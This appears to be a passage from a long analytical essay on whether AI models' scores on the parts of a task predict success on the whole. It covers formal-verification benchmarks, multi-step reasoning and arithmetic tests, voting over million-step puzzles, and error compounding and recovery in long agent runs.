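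VERINA's end-to-end test, like VeriContest's, requires the model to write a correct specification, but the model must then prove that its code meets the reference specification instead of its own. Ye and colleagues chose this rule because a model could otherwise make the proof trivial by writing code and a specification that are almost identical.

Proof scores on VERINA have since risen sharply. *Aristotle achieves SOTA 96.8% proof generation on VERINA* (Shanker, 2025) reports results for Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic. The 96.8% includes 160 statements that Aristotle proved (85% of the tasks) and 23 that it disproved by finding a counterexample. A disproof means that the benchmark's own code didn't meet its specification, so no model could have scored above 88% by proofs alone. As with SciCode, some apparent model failures were faults in the benchmark.

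Specification scores have improved less, and the original tests made them look better than they were. VERINA's tasks had an average of only six correct input-output pairs and 13 wrong outputs each. *VeriScale* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) expanded these to 370 and 1,114, using a search for wrong programs that could pass weak checks, such as a "sorting" function that merely reverses the list and is therefore right when the input is in descending order. With the stricter tests, GPT-5.5's code score fell from 96.83% to 86.24% and its specification score from 68.78% to 44.44%. Multiplying the two scores to forecast success on both parts gives 67% with the original tests and 38% with the stricter ones, so lenient tests on the parts can make a forecast for the whole much too high.

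Specification would therefore probably be the weakest stage of a system that combined Aristotle's proofs with GPT-5.5's code and specifications. But these results come from different systems, so we can't use them to calculate the combined system's end-to-end score. Partial results are common in this field. For example, *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that follow-up studies on CLEVER, a similar Lean benchmark, tested only parts of the process.

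Experiments on VERINA also provide more direct evidence that the stages depend on one another. In *P$^{3}$* (2026), agents received the specification and had to write both the code and the proof. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on 68.3% of tasks when it wrote the program first and the proof afterwards. Planning only the program in advance raised this to 69.8%, and planning the program and proof together raised it to 74.6%. Gemini 3 Pro gained more from joint planning, going from 60.8% to 72.0%. Some correct programs are easier to prove than others, and a proof score measured on code the model didn't write can't reflect its ability to choose a program that is easier to prove.

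### DafnyCOMP: joining functions with their specifications

VeriContest and VERINA combine the stages of work on a single problem, while *Local Success Does Not Compose* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests programs that combine several functions. Its benchmark, DafnyCOMP, has 300 programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Each program chains two to five functions, with each function's output passed as input to the next. The model gets the code without the functions' contracts and has to write contracts that let Dafny verify the whole program. This task is similar to CodeWalk's proof completion.

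The project page for *Local Success Does Not Compose* highlights a gap in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results. With eight attempts per program, the model produced at least one answer with valid syntax for 99% of programs, but at least one that Dafny verified for 7%. Both figures come from the same answers to the same composite tasks. The gap therefore shows that valid syntax is a poor sign of a correct proof, but it does not measure how well the model handles single functions.

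A better comparison is with single-function benchmarks, where Xu and colleagues report verification rates of 58.4% and 67.8%. If a program of three functions, about the average length, needed three independent successes at those rates, it would succeed 20% to 31% of the time. Xu and colleagues report an average of 3.7% for DafnyCOMP, but the scores in their table of 13 models average 1.3% with eight attempts. In the version presented at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, Xu and colleagues (2026) added 100 programs with more complex connections, and the best model scored 2% instead of 7% on the original type of chain.

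DafnyCOMP's results are therefore far below the product baseline, but joining is not the only reason. The 67.8% comes from DafnyBench, where models add the hints that Dafny needs to verify a program (Loughridge, Ahrenbach and colleagues, 2024). That is a different task from writing contracts. Xu and colleagues chose functions with complicated loops and branches, and their median program needs seven loop invariants (statements that stay true on every pass through a loop), compared with an average of two in DafnyBench. To isolate the effect of joining, researchers would have to remove the contracts from the same functions and test each function alone.

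Xu and colleagues also sorted 900 failures by cause:

- In 39.2%, a contract was too weak or otherwise unsuitable for the rest of the program, as in CodeWalk. One contract, for a function that adds up a number's digits, left out the guarantee that the result is never negative, which the next function needed.
- In 21.7%, the code and its specification or proof contradicted each other. One model included the claim that 0 is at least 1.
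- In 14.1%, the model lost track of an argument about a loop or a recursive function.
- The remaining 25.0% had other causes, including syntax errors and timeouts.

Only the first type clearly requires more than one function. The others could also occur in a function tested alone, though longer programs have more places where they can occur.

Much of the difficulty behind the low scores may come from working without feedback. To make the benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4 translated programs into Dafny piece by piece, with up to ten rounds of corrections based on the verifier's feedback, and produced 564 verified programs from 1,200 attempts. When the same model had to restore the contracts for 300 of those programs without that help, it succeeded on only 3.3%, even with eight attempts. This is evidence against Xu and colleagues' suggestion that the low scores reflect a fundamental limitation in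 how current models are built.

Later agents have also completed larger verified programs. *Vero* (2026) asks agents to write both code and proofs for 43 Lean projects, each with several modules. The best set-up completed 27 (63%), and every set-up failed on 10. *Vero* attributes the remaining failures to the difficulty of organizing a whole project rather than a lack of skill at individual proofs.

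## What do multi-step reasoning tests add?

Multi-step reasoning tests allow a cleaner comparison of parts and wholes than coding benchmarks do. Each part is small, such as one fact or one addition, and has a single known answer. Researchers can also lengthen a chain without making any step harder, whereas a larger program often has harder functions as well as more of them. In one case, researchers used a part score to correctly predict success on a task of more than a million steps, because each step was as isolated in the full task as it had been when the parts were tested. Part scores are much less predictive when the model has to choose the steps, keep track of its own earlier results or combine answers with a rule that sometimes fails.

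### Two-step questions

The simplest composite task is a question that needs two facts. To give the birth year of the author of *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas*, a model has to combine the fact that John Boyne wrote the book with the fact that he was born in 1971. In 2022, Press and colleagues tested GPT-3 models on such questions and introduced the compositionality gap, the share of questions a model gets wrong among those whose sub-questions it answers correctly. If a model answers both sub-questions correctly for 50 of 100 books but gets the combined question right for only 30 of those 50, the gap is 40%. The equivalent figure for GPT-5.6 Sol on CodeWalk's joined bugs was about 17%.

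In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) repeated the test with newer models and 18 types of task, including facts, translation and arithmetic. On four of the tasks, they compared models of different sizes, and models with and without reasoning.

| Comparison | Gap for the first model | Gap for the second |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion and 405 billion parameters | 72% | 39% |
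| OLMo 2, 1 billion and 32 billion parameters | 74% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and its reasoning version, R1 | 41% | 31% |
| GPT-4o and the reasoning model o4-mini | 49% | 18% |

Larger models had smaller gaps, but the improvement slowed with size, and Llama 3's gap did not shrink between 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. The prompts asked for only the answer, so a model without reasoning had to combine the two facts without writing down the first. This may explain why reasoning helped o4-mini so much, although OpenAI publishes too little about the model to be sure.

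For the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3, the gap ranged from 20% to 100% depending on the task. Across the 18 tasks, how often the model got both steps right did not correlate with how often it also got the whole question right. This may be partly because models don't always use the steps. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for the intermediate answer in the model's internal activity. They found it when the model translated a word's opposite into Spanish, but not when it gave the birth year of a film's director. The model may have learned some of these answers directly. However, whether the intermediate answer appeared was only weakly related to accuracy, so skipping steps doesn't explain much of the variation between tasks.

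### Longer arithmetic and paired problems

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) represented each task as a graph of small steps. To multiply 7 by 49, for example, a model multiplies 7 by 9 to get 63, writes 3 and carries 6. It then multiplies 7 by 4 to get 28, adds the 6 to get 34, and puts 34 in front of the 3 to get 343. GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right, and its accuracy fell to almost zero as the numbers got longer. The same happened with logic puzzles and with a problem about choosing numbers from a list.

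Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became nearly perfect on the sizes it had seen but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples showed every intermediate step. They concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training instead of following a general procedure.

Giving marks for each correct digit would overstate how much of a multiplication a model had carried out, because a model can get some digits without doing the full calculation. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a model can get the final digit of 347 × 286 from 7 × 6 alone. The first digit is also fairly easy to guess from the leading digits. Dziri and colleagues confirmed that models learn such shortcuts.

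In *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (2024), Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues joined pairs of grade-school word problems so that the answer to the first became a number in the second. For example, the first problem might be to find how many rolls a baker makes with 4 trays of 12, and the second to find how much a café pays for that many rolls at $2 each. The researchers compared each model's score on the pairs with the product baseline.

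Most models scored below this baseline, and the shortfall was larger for small, cheap and mathematics-specialized models. The product is a fairer baseline here than in most coding benchmarks because the paired problems are unrelated. An easy first problem does not make an easy second one more likely, so differences in difficulty should not raise the score for pairs above the product. The shortfall is therefore good evidence that joining the problems made them harder.

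### Help with the plan and the steps

A model that can do every step of a problem may still fail to choose the right steps. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these difficulties in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, using 354 mathematics problems. GPT-5.4 Thinking split each problem into milestones, or intermediate results. Six other models attempted each milestone separately. They also attempted the whole problem with no help, with a list of the milestones, and with the list plus each milestone's correct answer. The models had eight attempts at each task, and one success counted as solving it.

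Each model solved every milestone on its own but never the whole problem, even with all the milestone answers, for 33% to 48% of the problems, depending on the model. Excluding apparent grading errors, the range was 24% to 37%. These figures aren't a measure of how common such failures are in general, because Wang and colleagues kept only problems that the model Qwen3-8B-Base had failed eight times out of eight despite solving every milestone.

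The figures may also include failures unrelated to combining results. The models never attempted the last step separately, because its answer is essentially the answer to the whole problem. A model that couldn't do a difficult last step would therefore look the same as one that couldn't combine the milestones. Wang and colleagues re-examined 18 problems that they had classed as genuine composition failures. Another model of the same size solved 16 of them at least once when given the milestone answers, and five of the 18 had faulty reference answers.

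In at least one case, Qwen3-8B solved each of a problem's two milestones in all eight attempts, but failed the whole problem eight times even with both milestone answers in the prompt. Another model, gpt-oss-20b, solved the whole problem in six of eight attempts with the same help.

An experiment by Wang and colleagues gives stronger evidence that planning matters. They also tested Qwen3-8B on 38 problems that it had failed in a first round, taken from AIME, a US school mathematics contest. The model solved 17 when given the right list of milestones and 5 when given a list from a different problem. It solved 15 when given the milestone answers as well, so the answers didn't help further and the model had mostly lacked the plan. An average of sub-problem scores can't measure the difficulty of planning, because whoever divided the task has already done it.

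In a trial with ten coding problems, 6.5% of attempts passed with no help, 41.2% passed with a list of steps, and 88.8% passed with the list plus working helper functions. Joining finished functions was therefore the easy part of these problems, but ten problems are too few to support a general conclusion.

### Long runs with the plan supplied

The running-total task of Sinha and colleagues requires no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common words a value between −99 and 99. At each turn the model receives one word, looks up its value and adds it to the total. If the first three words have the values 20, −5 and 30, the correct answers are 20, 15 and 45.

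Sinha and colleagues measured accuracy in two ways. Turn accuracy measures only whether the latest change is correct. If the model wrongly reports 25 at the second turn and then 55 at the third, the third turn counts as correct because the model correctly added 30. Task accuracy requires every turn so far to be correct.

The tested models had 4 billion to 32 billion parameters and did not use reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the share of error-free runs fell below half within 15 turns. That implies an average success rate of 95.5% or less per turn. At a constant rate of 99%, the share would take 69 turns to fall to half.

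The first turn is a poor guide to the rest partly because it is easier. The total starts at zero, so the model only has to look up a number. Sinha and colleagues tested looking up numbers and adding pairs of numbers separately, and the models were almost perfect at each, even over many turns. Accuracy declined slowly when the models had to add given numbers to a running total, and faster when they also had to look the numbers up. The difficulty therefore came from doing both while keeping track of the total.

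Accuracy also fell within a run, partly because the prompt grew longer and partly because a model's earlier errors made new ones more likely, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. They suggest this happens because language models learn to produce likely continuations, and the most likely continuation of a series of wrong answers may be another wrong answer. Model size affected the two causes differently. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when all earlier answers in the prompt were correct, but their accuracy still dropped as the researchers inserted more errors.

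As in ChainSWE, failures that follow an earlier error lower the score on the parts but don't affect all-or-nothing success, because the whole task has already failed. Multiplying late-turn accuracies would therefore underestimate success on whole tasks. Self-conditioning matters more when a task allows recovery, since a model that has made one mistake is less likely to recover.

Reasoning before each answer removed the effect. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. Their training may have taught them to aim for correct answers instead of likely ones. They may also depend less on earlier turns because the prompt leaves out their previous reasoning. Deleting old turns from the prompt also helped models without reasoning, but this works only when the task doesn't require the older information. Asking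 models to check their earlier totals had mixed results.

Reasoning also let models do much more in a single answer. Without written working, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add more than six values at once. The table shows the longest list that leading reasoning models of 2025 could add with at least 80% accuracy. The last column gives the implied error rate per step, assuming that errors are independent and the model never corrects them.

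| Model | Longest list | Implied error rate per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

All four models would score at least 99.8% on a test of single steps, so a test with a few hundred questions could not reliably distinguish them. Yet GPT-5 could handle a list 18 times as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro could. These results count against Dziri and colleagues' suggestion that step-by-step working can't overcome the build-up of errors in long tasks.

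### A million steps with a vote at each one

A weaker model can also complete a long task if a separate program checks every step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* did this with the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi, whose shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. When leading models of 2025 were asked to write out the whole solution, they usually succeeded with up to five or six disks (at most 63 moves) and almost always failed with more.

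The paper's system, MAKER, instead prompts the model for one move at a time. Each prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the resulting position. Because the prompt includes nothing else from earlier in the run, the model's past errors can't accumulate there.

MAKER samples several answers at each step and stops when one answer has k more votes than any other. Suppose each vote is right with probability p and, in the worst case, all the wrong votes agree. For every sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead, swapping the right and wrong votes gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The first sequence has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the second. This ratio is therefore the odds that the vote chooses the right answer.

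If the model is right 99% of the time, a single vote has odds of 99 to 1. A lead of two raises them to 9,801 to 1, and a lead of three to about 970,000 to 1. For a task with s steps, the probability of getting all of them right is:

P(whole) = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ

The table applies this formula to the 20-disk puzzle.

| Required lead | Each vote right 99% of the time | Each vote right 99.9% of the time |
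|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 0% | 0% |
| 2 votes | 0% | 35% |
| 3 votes | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 votes | 98.9% | over 99.9% |

If each vote is right 99% of the time, raising the required lead by one vote allows a task about 99 times as long. An accurate model usually needs only k votes to gain a lead of k, so the number of votes per step rises slowly as the task grows.

Tests on a random sample of steps indicated that a three-vote lead would give GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning, at least a 95% chance of completing the puzzle. In the full run, it made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. One success can't confirm a 95% forecast, but the number of undecided steps also fell exponentially after the first three rounds of voting, as the formula predicts.

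The forecast worked because the test and the task gave the model the same kind of problem. This would be hard to arrange for most coding tasks. Someone would first have to know how to divide the task. For the Towers of Hanoi, the researchers supplied a strategy that determines the right move in every position. A programmer who could specify a coding task this precisely could often write an ordinary program to do it. The paper acknowledges that an ordinary program can solve the Towers of Hanoi, and it uses the puzzle only to test whether a model can carry out a plan.

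The steps also have to be small. If each vote covered 100 moves and each move had a 99% success rate, only 37% of votes would be entirely correct. With 1,000 moves per vote, only about one in 23,000 would be, and getting enough matching votes would take far too many attempts.

Voting also lowers accuracy on any step where a wrong answer is more common than the right one. If the right answer gets 40% of the votes on average and a single wrong answer gets the rest, voting until one answer leads by three picks the right one only 23% of the time. A step like this could ruin the whole run, yet the average success rate may not reveal it. In a preliminary test, two separate attempts at the same 10,000 steps had no errors in common. But in the full run, the first two votes were both wrong more often than independent errors would predict, and one step needed 18 rounds of voting. MAKER reduced these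 correlated errors by discarding answers that were unusually long or in the wrong format.

Finally, the program has to detect when two answers agree. This is easy for a move in a puzzle, but two correct versions of `travel_time` may share few lines. Voting on code would need tests or another way to decide whether two functions do the same thing.

Sinha and colleagues found that voting barely improved performance on the running total. One likely reason is that the model they used, Gemma 3 12B, could not handle two additions in one turn without reasoning, so the right answer may not have been the most common among the votes. The votes also shared a prompt containing the model's earlier answers, which could have caused the same mistakes across votes.

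### When the rule for combining parts is wrong

A model can answer every part of a problem correctly and still get the whole wrong. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (Shin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows this with addition. To add 1160 and 2245 in two-digit blocks, a model adds 11 and 22 to get 33, then 60 and 45 to get 105. Both sums are right, but writing them side by side gives 33105 instead of 3405. This method works only if no digit carries from one block to the next.

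A whole task can go wrong because a part contains an error or because the rule for combining the parts doesn't apply. The share of whole tasks that go wrong therefore can't exceed the share with an error in a part plus the share where the rule fails. When Shin and colleagues used the combining rule to add numbers of up to 23 digits, 83.5% of the answers were wrong, and the rule failed on 83.3% of the problems. Almost none of the errors came from the blocks, so a higher score on the blocks would have made no visible difference. The courier program has the same fault, since its functions are correct but the rule for connecting them leaves out the change of units.

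Shin and colleagues also compared direct answering, where the model solves the whole problem at once, with decomposed answering, where the same model solves the parts and a fixed procedure combines them. They then trained the models on answers assembled from parts, leaving out additions where the rule fails, and tested direct answering again.

| Task | Direct, before training | Decomposed, before training | Direct, after training |
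|---|---|---|---|
| Adding numbers of 8 to 23 digits | 0.0% | 23.2% | 93.7% |
| Finding the longest run of one symbol in a string | 59.8% | 87.9% | 97.6% |
| Finding a route through 2 to 13 rooms | 0.0% | 88.6% | 80.9% |
| Writing pipelines of 2 to 6 commands | 5.2% | 94.9% | 88.1% |
| Answering four-step questions (Qwen3.5-9B) | 38.3% | 43.9% | 51.5% |

The pipelines, which process text with a series of Bash commands, are the closest of these tasks to ordinary programming. Before training on pipelines, the model could write 118 of the 119 commands correctly when asked for one at a time, which implies a success rate of about 97% on the pipelines. The decomposed score was close, at 94.9%, because joining correct commands with Bash's pipe symbol always gives a correct pipeline. The direct score was only 5.2%.

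The direct score probably understates how well the model could combine commands. Shin and colleagues had first trained it on single commands only, and it answered about 70% of the multi-step requests with just one command. One round of training on pairs mostly corrected this. A large gap between performance on the parts and on the whole can therefore disappear quickly when it comes from unfamiliarity with the longer format.

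For addition, the decomposed score of 23.2% almost exactly matches the 23.3% of test problems in which no digit carries between blocks. After training, the model scored 93.7% when answering directly, even though its training on longer numbers included no carries between blocks. It may have learned to carry from examples within blocks. A model that answers directly can therefore succeed where combining its part answers in a fixed way would fail.

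The four-step questions show another way that success on a whole task can exceed what success on its parts predicts. When Qwen3.5-9B produced training answers for these questions, its success rates on the four steps were 87%, 75%, 72% and 61%, which multiply to 28%. Yet 70.5% of its final answers were correct, and more than half of those correct answers followed at least one step marked wrong. The grader accepted alternative wordings for final answers but not for steps, which explains some of the difference. The model also saw the original question again at the last step, so it could sometimes answer correctly despite an earlier mistake.

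## Do errors multiply over long agent tasks?

Long agent tasks succeed more often than they would if errors simply multiplied, partly because graders don't check every step and partly because mistakes cluster in the same runs. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view, which is common, in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* They argue that small errors compound across dependent steps until an agent that is reliable on short tasks almost always fails on long ones. By this reasoning, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time would complete 0.6% of 100-step tasks.

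Like the product baseline, this reasoning assumes that every step matters, that agents never repair a mistake and that errors are independent.

### Chains of 20 subtasks

APIFlow-Bench, by Wan and colleagues, directly tests this argument. They work for Postman, which makes software for building and testing APIs, the interfaces programs use to request data and services from each other. They used one family of AI models to create the tasks and confirm that an agent could solve them. Models from that family also appear in the results, but the top scorer comes from a different family.

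In one job with a single subtask, a nightly request for a reading fails because an access token has expired. The agent has to renew the token, request the current reading, and report its value and reference number. In a chain, the agent starts from the original state of a simulated system and receives one short instruction describing the goal of the last subtask. Some earlier subtasks produce something the agent needs later, such as an identifier.

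Nineteen models each attempted all 467 tasks five times. They succeeded in 92.9% of attempts at single subtasks and 74.4% of attempts at 20-part chains. The product baseline for the chains was 41.4%.

The 74.4% figure covers nine of the eleven systems with 20-part chains. Wan and colleagues left out the other two because no model passed the full chain in either. Including them lowers the success rate to 60.9%, which is still well above 41.4%.

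### Do agents do all 20 parts?

Wan and colleagues attribute the chains' lead over the baseline to selective grading and to each system's competence being correlated across subtasks. Selective grading may explain most of the lead. They note that efficient runs make less than one call per subtask, and the median successful run on a 20-part chain made 14 calls. Just renewing a token and requesting a reading takes two calls. Many successful runs therefore can't have included all 20 subtasks, at least not as the agent would have done them separately.

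As a rough calculation, a baseline of 41.4% for 20 parts corresponds to an average success rate of 95.7% per part. At that rate, 14 independent parts would all succeed 54% of the time, and seven would all succeed 74% of the time. If a typical chain depended on only about seven of its subtasks, independent errors would be enough to explain the observed rate. Depending on so few is plausible because Wan and colleagues deliberately made links between subtasks sparse.

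The two excluded systems also fit this explanation. They contain 17 of the 18 chains that no model passed, and their grader checks intermediate steps most strictly. However, agents may fail those chains for a different reason. The short instruction doesn't mention some of the steps that the grader checks, so an agent could do everything it was asked and still fail.

There is less direct evidence for correlated competence. The baseline already accounts for some models being better and some systems being easier, so any remaining correlation would have to arise within one model's work on one system. Wan and colleagues published the transcripts of all 44,362 runs, so other researchers could count the subtasks each successful agent completed and measure how much each explanation contributes.

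### Failures at the last step

Most failures on the 20-part chains came at the end. Agents failed 219 of 855 runs in the nine systems. In 169 of these failures (77%), the agent had brought the system to the correct final state but didn't deliver the correct answer. It reported a wrong value, left out a required field or never formally submitted an answer.

Two systems account for almost all of the fall from 93% to 74%. Of the 169 delivery failures, 167 occurred in these two systems, where agents succeeded in only 4% and 18% of runs. In the other seven systems, agents completed about 92% of the 20-part chains, almost the same as their success rate on single subtasks.

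If every extra step carried its own risk, success should have fallen in all nine systems. Wan and colleagues suggest instead that a longer chain gives an agent more chances to meet the one subtask or report it can't handle. But the agent has to give the answer to the last subtask in each chain, so the low scores in the two difficult systems may come from a difficult last subtask and have little to do with length.

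### Ranking models by their single-subtask scores

Single-subtask scores identify the weakest models in APIFlow-Bench but are almost useless for ranking the rest. The table shows nine of the 19 models. The chain scores cover all eleven systems.

| Model | Single subtasks | 20-part chains (90% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.9% | 72.7% (45.5–90.9%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.0% | 69.1% (45.5–90.9%) |
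| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 95.6% | 69.1% (47.3–89.1%) |
| GLM-5.2 | 93.9% | 65.5% (40.0–85.5%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92.9% | 63.6% (36.4–81.8%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.5% | 60.0% (36.4–81.8%) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94.4% | 56.4% (30.9–81.8%) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 88.2% | 56.4% (30.9–81.8%) |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 76.7% | 43.6% (23.6–63.6%) |

Across all 19 models, the rank correlation between single-subtask scores and chain scores is about 0.51. The four models that score below 92% on single subtasks are all near the bottom on chains. Among the other 15, the correlation is about 0.02. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, has the best single-subtask score but comes twelfth on chains.

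Despite this result, skill at single subtasks may still matter for whole chains. The single-subtask scores of those 15 models differ by only four percentage points, so a little luck can change their order. The chain scores are also imprecise, and every model's confidence interval overlaps every other's.

But overlapping intervals don't prove that the models are equally good. The intervals are wide mainly because there are only eleven systems and some are much harder than others. Since every model was tested on the same eleven, comparing two models system by system could show differences that can't be seen from the separate intervals.

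### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Models differ much more in how consistently they solve tasks than in how many they can solve at least once. Wan and colleagues compared the five attempts at each of the 467 tasks. The share of tasks that a model solved at least once ranged from 85.4% to 92.3%, while the share it solved all five times ranged from 42.2% to 86.1%.

Solving a task five times in a row is like completing a five-part task whose parts are identical. GPT-5.4 mini succeeded in 68.5% of all its attempts. If its chance of success had been the same on every task, it would have solved 15% of tasks all five times and 99.7% at least once. Instead, it solved 42.2% all five times, and no model solved more than 92.3% at least once. The likely reason is again that some tasks were easy for GPT-5.4 mini and others nearly impossible.

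When models had to succeed on all five attempts at a task, the best ones scored only two to four points below their average, compared with 26 points for GPT-5.4 mini. Consistency matters because an agent that sends payments or changes customer records often can't try again if the first attempt goes wrong.

### Estimating rare successes from milestones

Multiplying the success rates of a task's stages can also give an estimate of a whole-task success rate that is too low to measure directly. If an agent completes a task 1% of the time, there is a 37% chance that 100 attempts will all fail. But if the task has two stages and the agent completes each one 10% of the time, 100 attempts at each stage will produce about ten successes, enough for a rough estimate of both rates.

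*Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong et al., 2024) used this idea. Its milestone method divides a task into stages in a fixed order, starts the agent at each stage as if it had completed the earlier ones, and multiplies the success rates of the stages. When the solutions for the earlier stages are written by humans, this is the same as multiplying gold-prefix scores.

Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested the method on ten tasks involving logic, mathematics, running Python code and command-line use. They ran agents, mostly based on GPT-4o, 100 times on each whole task and 100 times on each milestone. Where possible, they started later stages from the agents' own successful work instead of a human solution, so the measured rates should be close to the conditional rates the chain rule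 requires.

Under the first scoring rule, a run succeeded only if the agent submitted the right result for every milestone in the right order. The true success rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% confidence interval for only one of the ten tasks. When only the final answer mattered, the true rate fell outside the interval for seven tasks, and the estimate was too low every time.

The main problem was the assumption that an agent must pass every milestone, not the multiplication itself, because the tasks and the arithmetic were the same under both rules. An agent can fill in a crossword in many orders, for example, and a method that allows only one order leaves out the other ways to succeed.

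Højmark and colleagues chose tasks where each stage depended on the one before, which should have favoured the method. They expect larger underestimates for open-ended work such as debugging a big program. In a safety test, an underestimate is more dangerous than an overestimate, because the tester may conclude that a model can't do something harmful when it can.

The test was small and used models from 2024, but its result agrees with APIFlow-Bench's. In both, multiplying the part scores underestimated the success rate on whole tasks when agents could succeed without completing every part.

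### How mistakes cluster

Even when every step matters, long runs can succeed more often than the average error rate suggests, because mistakes tend to follow other mistakes. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied this in 2,518 agent runs, most of them by models from 2025. Every step in the software and command-line runs is labeled correct or incorrect. A step is incorrect if the agent's decision is wrong given the evidence it has at the time and leads away from a solution.

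| | Software tasks | Command-line tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Next step is wrong after a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Next step is wrong after a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Runs with no labelled mistake | 54% | 55% |
| Success rate of runs with a mistake | 72% | 19% |
| Success rate of runs with no mistake | about 76% | about 50% |

The last row is a calculation from the other shares that Rahman and colleagues published.

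Suppose an agent attempts a 50-step software task, with a 3.0% chance of an error at each step as long as every earlier step was correct. It finishes without an error 22% of the time (0.97⁵⁰). Combining this 3.0% rate with the 40.4% error rate after a wrong step gives an average error rate of 4.8% over a long run. If errors occurred at that average rate regardless of earlier steps, only about 9% of runs would be error-free. The clustering of errors therefore more than doubles the share of error-free runs without changing the average number of errors.

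These rates evidently cover all 565 software runs, including the successful ones. Rahman and colleagues' data include 17,117 software steps, of which 737 (4.3%) are wrong, which is close to the 4.8% implied by the two rates. Failed runs alone would give a much higher error rate. If each step independently had a 4.3% chance of being wrong, 11% of 50-step runs would be free of errors.

The full data also show that clustering after a mistake is only part of the explanation. The average software run has 30 steps. At that length, an evenly spread error rate of 4.3% would leave 27% of runs without a mistake, and a 3.0% chance of a mistake at each step would leave 40%, but the actual share was 54%. Differences in run length account for some of the gap, but some tasks were probably also much easier for the agents than others.

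Differences between tasks also mean that the jump from 3.0% to 40.4% probably overstates how much one error raises the chance of another. A wrong step is a sign that the task is hard, and on a hard task the next step is more likely to fail even if the first error had no effect. Rahman and colleagues conclude that one error makes the next more likely, which is probably true to some extent, given the self-conditioning in Sinha and colleagues' tests, but the data don't separate that effect from task difficulty.

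### How often agents recover

In the software runs, making a mistake hardly affected whether the agent solved the task. Agents solved 72% of tasks when they made at least one labelled mistake and about 76% when they made none. Treating every wrong step as fatal would therefore badly underestimate their success rate.

The difference was much larger in the command-line runs, at 19% compared with about 50%. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to feedback. Failing tests and error messages show software agents that something is wrong, and passing tests confirm a fix. Command-line agents noticed their mistakes more often but had fewer ways to check a repair. Within each kind of task, agents that noticed their first mistake recovered about as often as agents that didn't.

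The overall recovery rate of 30.5% is not very informative, because the difference depends so much on the type of task that the rate mostly reflects how many command-line runs there are. The comparison between runs with and without mistakes is also imperfect, since runs with mistakes may involve harder tasks.

A perfect score on individual steps doesn't guarantee success on the whole task either. About half of the failed software runs and 43% of the failed command-line runs contained no single decisive mistake. According to Rahman and colleagues, these failures built up gradually through several weak decisions.

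Smaller models may be much worse at repairing their own errors. *ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026) examined runs by Qwen3-8B on two multi-turn tool-use benchmarks. GPT-5.6 Terra, as judge, found errors in 84% of the runs and 19% of the steps. Qwen3-8B later corrected only 19% of its wrong steps, and it corrected every error in only 14% of the runs that contained any.

These figures are not directly comparable with those of Rahman and colleagues. Li and Cai count a recovery only if the agent corrects the error, while Rahman and colleagues count one whenever the agent eventually solves the task. An agent can succeed without correcting a mistake if the mistake doesn't affect the final result.

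### A half-life for agents

Most real tasks don't come with a list of steps, so researchers often measure a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. METR has used this measure to estimate each agent's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the agent completes half the time. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that success falls as tasks get longer because an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of human working time.

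This chance of failing at a given point, having succeeded so far, is known as the hazard. A constant hazard gives the formula:

P(success) = 0.5^(t/h)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task and h is the agent's half-life (its 50% horizon). An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. As in the product baseline, success rates multiply, but across minutes instead of parts, so doubling the length of a task squares the success rate.

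The model also gives the horizon for any other success rate. The 80% horizon should be the 50% horizon multiplied by ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32. METR estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR's own estimate of the 80% horizon was 15 minutes, which is close enough to fit the model given the noise in the data.

Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes. He presented this only as a hypothesis about one set of tasks. He also warned in a footnote that a mixture of easy and hard tasks could make the hazard appear to fall with length even if it was constant within each task.

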